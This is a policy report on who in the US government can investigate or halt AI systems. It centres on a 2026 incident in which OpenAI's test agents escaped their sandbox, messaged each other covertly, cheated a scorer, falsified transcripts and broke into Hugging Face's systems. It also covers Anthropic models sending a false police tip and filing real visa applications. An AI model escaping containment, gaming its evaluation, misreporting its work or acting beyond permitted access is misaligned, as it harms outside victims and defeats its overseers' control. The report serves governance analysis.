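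OpenAI's delay is some evidence that the feud was not the main reason for Anthropic's treatment. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month, yet it also had to wait. But the cases also differed in other ways. OpenAI agreed to the request, having just seen what happened when Anthropic refused one. Its model had also not yet been released to the public, so no customer lost a tool already in use.

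The request to OpenAI did less damage than the order to Anthropic but was harder to challenge. Legion could take an export order to court, while a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could object only to OpenAI's decision to cooperate.

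## AI agents that broke out: which agency is told and which may act

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI had delayed at the administration's request. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. The voluntary review in President Trump's June order takes place before a release, so it would not normally have covered the prototype.

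OpenAI was testing how well AI models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. It ran the models as thousands of separate agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in an attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack anyone, and METR concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat the test's automated scorer.

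### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day as METR. Its account begins well before the attack:

- On May 26, agents reached the internet through a software flaw. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
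- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7.
- From July 11 to 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- On July 19, another alert went off at OpenAI. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.
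- On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running again. It told the public the next day.
- On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29.

The attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Many agents had also stopped early on July 12, when their test runs ended for a reason METR could not establish. But agents in later tests were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

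A halt would have done the most good between July 5 and July 7. OpenAI's responders knew by then that agents had taken over an internal system, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the agents' messages to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". An outside official with the power to keep the tests closed might have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had told them what it found on July 5. Sandia's engineers had a similar problem when the armed services were slow to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

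METR's report is an independent check on what the agents did, but not on how OpenAI responded. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and its own investigation and repairs were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on whom it told and when.

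### Which officials knew

Hugging Face seems to have been the first to tell the government. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to unnamed "law enforcement agencies". When OpenAI came forward five days later, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

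OpenAI's report describes its dealings with Hugging Face, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the maker of the flawed software. Its timeline and its account of the response mention no government body. OpenAI may have told officials privately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July, according to ARY News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. By August 4 the administration had said little publicly except that officials were monitoring the hack. No public account shows which agency OpenAI told first, or whether any agency knew before the July 21 announcement.

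OpenAI probably had no federal duty to report what its agents had done. A 2022 statute provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, but it puts that duty on the victim. Nothing comparable covers a developer whose agents break into somebody else's computers.

California's law for AI developers may not cover this case either. Since January 2026 it has required them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, which would have given OpenAI until about August 4. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts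 it evaluated, but OpenAI could dispute that this shows such a risk. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

### Who may investigate and who may halt

Several federal bodies could claim a role in a case like this, but most have much stronger powers to ask questions than to stop a machine.

| Body | Power to investigate | Power to halt |
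|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate computer crimes and search for evidence with a judge's warrant | Seize equipment with a warrant, but not order a company to end a test |
| CISA | Help victims that ask, and examine attacks on civilian federal networks | Order civilian agencies to protect or disconnect their own systems |
| NSA | Gather foreign intelligence, and test models that developers submit | Issue security directives for systems that handle classified information |
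| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive business practices | Ask a federal court for an injunction |
| Commerce Department | Test models voluntarily through CAISI, and investigate breaches of export rules | Restrict exports and foreigners' access to technology |
| Congressional committees | Subpoena documents and witnesses | None, unless Congress passes a law |

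None of these bodies could itself have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, but a judge could have if the FTC had asked and made its case. Hugging Face might also have sought an injunction, because the main federal computer-crime statute lets victims sue. But that statute is aimed at people who break in intentionally, and OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing. Prosecutors would have had the same problem. A Commerce Department letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June would have been a poor fit because it would have restricted foreigners, not the American employees running a test.

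The lack of power to halt the tests probably made little difference in July, because OpenAI began stopping them within hours of the alert on July 19. It would matter more if a company disagreed that there was any danger, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. Nothing public suggests that agencies fought over the Hugging Face case. The harmful delay happened inside OpenAI, and no rule required the company to tell an agency about the earlier incidents.

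CISA gained a more direct interest in late September, when OpenAI said its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to Axadle's *Trump promotes AI industry self-regulation at lunch with technology executives*. CISA could issue directives requiring civilian agencies to close the gaps the agents had found in agency websites, but it still had no authority over OpenAI.

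### How long the victims waited

A victim can learn of an incident late because the developer has not noticed it, or because the developer has noticed it but not yet disclosed it. The delay in the Hugging Face case was mainly of the first kind. A case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, had both kinds of delay.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the developer told the affected body |
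|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | September 10 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |

OpenAI discovered the incident in August and told the Australian government between ten days and nearly six weeks later, depending on the exact date of discovery. The company admitted the incident publicly later in September, and a hearing followed in October. Axadle describes the incident only as an attempt to reach an Australian government website, so it is unclear how far the agents got.

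OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened, since it was searching millions of old test and training records. But it had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, early in its investigation. An early warning would also have let Australian officials start checking their own records for damage.

The Philadelphia case was slow for a different reason: Anthropic took about two months to detect that a model it was testing had sent the police a false tip in July. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the police criticised the delay. A rule requiring immediate notice would have shortened it by a week or two at most. Shortening it further would have required Anthropic to monitor its tests better.

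### The confidential talks at the White House

The White House was discussing safety with AI companies in private while the public was learning about the Hugging Face attack. On August 4 the president's advisers met staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the voluntary testing programme. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) describes the safety measures under discussion as secret and says technology companies were also offering ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

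White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials met almost daily for months to consider limits on AI, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed sources. White House officials also held regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic. Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, often wanted more scrutiny. David Sacks, the investor who had advised Trump on AI, wanted less, as did the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The report says that those who wanted less scrutiny seemed to be winning.

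On September 15 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research under secretary, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, discussed AI safety risks with Tom Brown, Anthropic's top executive in Washington. At the time, the Pentagon was telling a court that Anthropic was a danger. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* quotes a defence official as saying that the department's stance on the company "has not changed".

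There are good reasons to keep technical details confidential, since companies may speak more openly in private and public discussion of unrepaired weaknesses could help attackers. Those reasons do not explain why the government would withhold the basic rules, such as which incidents a company should report and to whom. Unless those rules are public, other companies cannot know what officials expect of them, and Congress cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

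On the day of the August meeting, five Democratic senators objected in a letter to Trump and called for a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions", partly because customers might find Chinese models cheaper and more predictable. A test before release would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a developer's own testing. Congress had not acted by the end of September. After AI executives met Trump on September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

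### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor and Michael. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to it.

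The choice of leaders is odd for a body that deals with runaway agents. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. He now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). None of the leaders named in October runs the FBI, CISA or the Commerce Department, which investigate break-ins, defend civilian networks and restrict exports. The Force will need their cooperation for most of what it might want to do about an incident.

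The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them. Counting from Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) instead counts from October 15, when the Force held its first meeting and adopted its charter, which would make the due date February 12. The Force is also reviewing how companies report AI incidents and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters.

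Its first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

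The Force has cited no statute that requires immediate disclosure. Stan reports that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said that companies were responsible for what their agents did. But the Force cannot order a company to report an incident, hand over its records or switch off a model. It can recommend a law, divide work among agencies, and press their heads to use the powers they have. Ferguson, for example, could bring a case through the FTC, and the Pentagon could require reporting in its contracts, though that would bind only its suppliers.

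A White House warning can still put strong pressure on a company, even without a statute behind it. Anthropic had already lost most of its Pentagon business and, for 18 days, its newest models. A company that wants federal contracts will probably report an incident when Clayton asks. But a future president could drop the demand as easily as Trump's officials made it.

The Force assigned Michael to design a system for developers to warn the government of break-ins and other incidents. He knows the technology and the companies, but he also wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The D.C. Circuit had already counted a few refused questions against Claude, so Anthropic could reasonably worry about what the Pentagon would do with a frank report of something worse. Hoefer sees a more general problem, which is that a candid report can also show regulators, prosecutors and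 plaintiffs what a company's engineers knew and when. A company that fears this may report late or report only the minimum. Michael could reduce the risk by sending the reports to an office that doesn't buy from the companies and isn't fighting them in court.

The best model for such a system is probably the voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the Force's first meeting. It defines a "control incident" as a case where an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses and provides channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

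Under that definition, OpenAI would have had an incident to report by July 5, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The agencies could then have asked OpenAI why it was ready to resume testing on July 7, and warned other companies that agents under test were getting out. They could not have known which company the agents would attack, and they had no power to stop the tests from resuming.

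The Force's later work is harder to follow. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models. If these advisers are the White House technology council that Sacks co-chairs, a leading opponent of regulation will help write the report. No binding rule on reporting incidents appears to have followed by early December.

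## Proposals for who should hold authority

Below the president, nobody in the American government has clear authority to decide what happens when a tester finds a serious danger in an AI model that an intelligence agency already uses. Some proposals would give that authority to a civilian agency, and others would give it to the defence and intelligence agencies or a state-run project. A third group would leave the models with the companies that make them, overseen by outside evaluators.

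To compare these proposals, suppose the NSA runs a company's model on its own classified computers to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Hospitals use the same model over the internet to repair their software. A tester finds that during long tasks the model sometimes breaks into computers it has no instructions to touch, then deletes the evidence. The hospitals need a warning, and somebody has to decide whether the NSA may keep using the model if the agency says it cannot do without it.

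### A civilian agency with powers in law

Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security nonprofit, wants Congress to create an independent AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. He argues that Congress has to provide a credible evaluator, because officials may otherwise act on claims that nobody has checked. He says it also has to provide a legal power to act on the evaluator's findings, since officials who lack one resort to unsuitable tools such as export controls.

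The agency Rasser proposes would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If somebody later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and gave its reasons in writing within 30 days. A company could also challenge the order in court. Remedies would range from a patch for a narrow bypass to emergency restrictions for a grave threat.

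Although developers spend months testing their own models, Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would only be checking one claim against results it already had. That is plausible for a bypass like the one Amazon reported, but a fault that appears only in long tasks on a classified network could be much harder to reproduce in three days.

The bills before Congress divide up these powers differently.

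| Proposal | Who could act | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Test models whose developers agree | Past the House Science Committee |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI and the attorney general | Oversee private auditors; seek fines and court orders | Draft of June 2 |
| FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict a model | Introduced July 23; one sponsor is revising it |
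| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Introduced July 23; in committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy secretary | Test models before release, with fines for developers that refuse | Introduced September 2025 |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law for five years and authorise $20 million a year. Its director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send findings straight to the National Security Council. But testing would remain voluntary, and the bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate or enforce. In the hypothetical case, the director could take the finding to the White House without going through the commerce secretary, but the NSA could keep using the model. The director might also need the company's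 consent to tell the hospitals what was wrong, because the bill protects whatever a company shares with CAISI.

The House Science Committee advanced the bill on June 25, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Some members wanted to authorise more money, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million, Transformer reports. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

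The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for three years and have CAISI license private organisations to audit developers. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so auditors could disregard what a model might do in the NSA's lawful operations.

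Their later FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary temporarily stop a developer from working on a model, releasing it or using it internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. An order could protect the hospitals by making the company withdraw the model, but it is less clear that it would cover the NSA's copy, because the secretary's power is over developers.

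The AI Kill Switch Act would not help in the hypothetical case. It would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains that this power depends on an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), so a danger that a tester found before it hurt anybody would not trigger the power.

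None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In November, Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the summer's AI bill before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. A Democratic bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

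The main objection to a civilian agency is that the industry would capture it, especially if it relied on outside evaluators. Rasser replies that the present system is worse because results depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it with public money instead of industry fees. These are sensible protections against capture by companies, but he also wants the agency to borrow staff from the NSA. They would bring badly needed expertise, but in the hypothetical case they would be judging a tool their permanent employer wanted to keep.

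### Leadership by defence or intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of AI models by the NSA and other agencies before release, according to the James Madison Institute. The June order adopted part of this idea by letting the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Pentagon, the State Department or the Energy Department, Transformer reports. They worry that Commerce's job of promoting growth conflicts with safety, and they think the Pentagon has "subject matter expertise" in military use.

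The best reason for giving an agency authority over its own copy of a model is its staff's expertise. If the NSA's copy developed a fault, the agency's testers would know how their colleagues used the model and could reproduce the fault on the same classified network. The director could switch off the copy that afternoon without asking another department.

The objection is that he would also be the one to lose the intelligence. He could reasonably decide that the operation was worth the risk, but no one would speak for the people whose computers the model might attack. The hospitals would hear about the fault only if he chose to tell them. Secrecy would make a bad decision hard to detect, as it did during the five years when the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself.

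Supporters can reply that an agency could separate its testers from its users and report in secret to Congress. The Pentagon's operational test office works roughly this way, but it has no vote on fielding autonomous weapons and could not stop Hegseth from halving its staff. A separate test office inside the NSA would therefore need the power to stop the model and some protection for its budget.

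The James Madison Institute objects that the plan reported in May is "arguably more intrusive" than President Biden's requirement that companies share test results with the government, which Trump had condemned as a threat to innovation. Giving the review to an intelligence agency does not make it less burdensome for companies, which may find a secret rule harder to follow than a public one.

### A state-run project

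The most far-reaching proposal is for the government to build or take over the most capable models itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government project that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that "no startup can handle superintelligence." The commission mainly wanted to beat China. The stronger argument is about safety, since a government that held the only copy of a model could keep it from thieves and customers until it had finished testing.

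A smaller role for the Energy Department has more support in Congress. Its laboratories already assess nuclear weapons and have some of the government's largest computers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the department to run the evaluation programme proposed in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of models above a set amount of computing power would have to take part before release or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The companies would keep their models, so the programme would be compulsory testing rather than a state-run project.

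Trump's Genesis Mission, which he ordered in November 2025, uses the Department of Energy's computers and data for AI in science. The order calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the mission does not take over companies' models.

In the hypothetical case, an Energy Department laboratory would hold the model and the NSA would use it through a secure connection. A laboratory tester who found the fault could ask for the connection to be cut, much as the Atomic Energy Commission could once withhold a bomb's core. No other arrangement gives a tester such direct influence over access to the model. But the NSA would soon want its own copy for the sake of speed, as the armed services argued in the 1950s. Copying a model is far easier than moving a bomb, and once the NSA had a copy, the laboratory could only give advice.

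This arrangement would also involve more secrecy than the others. If hospitals were using a private model with a similar fault, its maker might never learn what the laboratory had found. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but also calls such classification "a classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

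Critics of a state-run project worry most about concentration of power, because one president would control the country's most capable AI and no company could refuse him as Anthropic refused Hegseth. Supporters could answer that Congress can divide possession, use and testing between agencies by statute. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that Congress cannot easily anticipate all the choices involved in building and using government AI. Congress could instead vote on each major use, but it would need many more technical staff with security clearances to do that well.

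### Companies keep the models

Private companies already hold most frontier models, and some writers would leave them there. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, wants the government to "set standards rather than strong-arm AI companies", partly because the companies could move abroad. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) asks for written notice, time to respond and a right of appeal, so that "companies are not switched off on verbal claims". In a case like Fable 5's, officials would disclose the bypass to the company in confidence and give it a set period to fix it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

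Supporters also argue that companies can release new models faster without a government licence. Lawfare notes that even people who favour regulation fear that licensing could stifle innovation and hurt American companies competing with China. Rasser replies that a 30-day review would mostly run alongside the companies' own tests and would be a "known, priceable cost", unlike a sudden shutdown. His reply is fair as long as the agency has enough staff to finish reviews on time.

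The FRONTIER Act would leave models with companies, but licensed private organisations would continually assess the largest developers, according to BillTrack50. These evaluators might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Under the bill, according to Trahan's summary, the Government Accountability Office would report yearly on whether they are independent of the industry. The bill also gives a small office many duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists them, including licensing the evaluators, reviewing confidential incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

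In the hypothetical case, the company could repair the hospitals' version within days of hearing from its evaluator. It could do much less about the NSA's copy. The evaluator might have no clearance and might not even know that the agency used the model. Trump's June memorandum would also keep the company from switching that copy off, and a company that protested publicly might fear the treatment Anthropic received. So private custody would probably protect the hospitals well but give poor protection to strangers on foreign networks.

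### Rules for when agencies disagree

All four arrangements need a way to resolve the dispute with the NSA. Several useful rules exist for other machines, but hardly any apply to an AI model that an agency is using.

| Rule | In force now | Proposed for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Three officials for most offensive autonomous weapons; the European Commission for the EU's rules on AI models | Commerce secretary (FRONTIER Act) |
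| Deadline | Five business days to object to a plan for a software flaw, then seven to discuss it | 72 hours for an emergency review, 30 days for written reasons (Rasser) |
| Temporary stop | An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval stays out of service until it gets it, unless there is a waiver | Provisional order of about 45 days (FRONTIER Act) |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Accredited evaluators and a classified computing site (Rasser) |
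| Appeal | Agencies can take a dispute over a software flaw up to the president; companies can sue | Faster court cases (FRONTIER Act) |
| Later publication | Some yearly counts of software flaws disclosed | Unclassified findings (Rasser) |

A review deadline can favour the reviewer or the developer, depending on what happens when it passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed office would lose its influence. The default is safer for autonomous weapons, which cannot enter service without the required signature.

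The hardest choice is whether the NSA should have to stop running the model while the agencies argue. Stopping would protect people whose computers the model might attack, but the NSA might miss a foreign attack during those weeks. One compromise would stop the model by default but let the president approve a specific operation in writing for a limited time. Congress could adapt the rules for covert action, which require written approval and a report to the intelligence committees but not publication.

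Outside reviewers can work with secrets if the law gives them access. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, examines the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and publishes safety recommendations. It cannot order the department to do anything, but the energy secretary has to accept or reject each recommendation in writing. A similar board for AI could at least prevent an agency from ignoring a tester's warning, which the Air Force was free to do with Sandia's.

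The bills address a company's right of appeal more fully than a tester's. Companies need a faster way to appeal, since Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit to rule on its supply-chain case. But the tester who found the fault would also need a way to appeal if the commerce secretary sided with the NSA. The process for software flaws already gives agencies one.

Europe has gone further in naming a decision-maker. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission is the sole enforcer of the EU's rules for AI models, and it can require a company to withdraw a model from the market. That would help the hospitals, but a member state's intelligence service could probably keep using its own copy because the Act excludes national security.

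Publication can usually wait until the company has repaired the fault, as long as someone has to justify any longer delay. A House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not make anyone liable, which might make companies and agencies more willing to tell it what went wrong.
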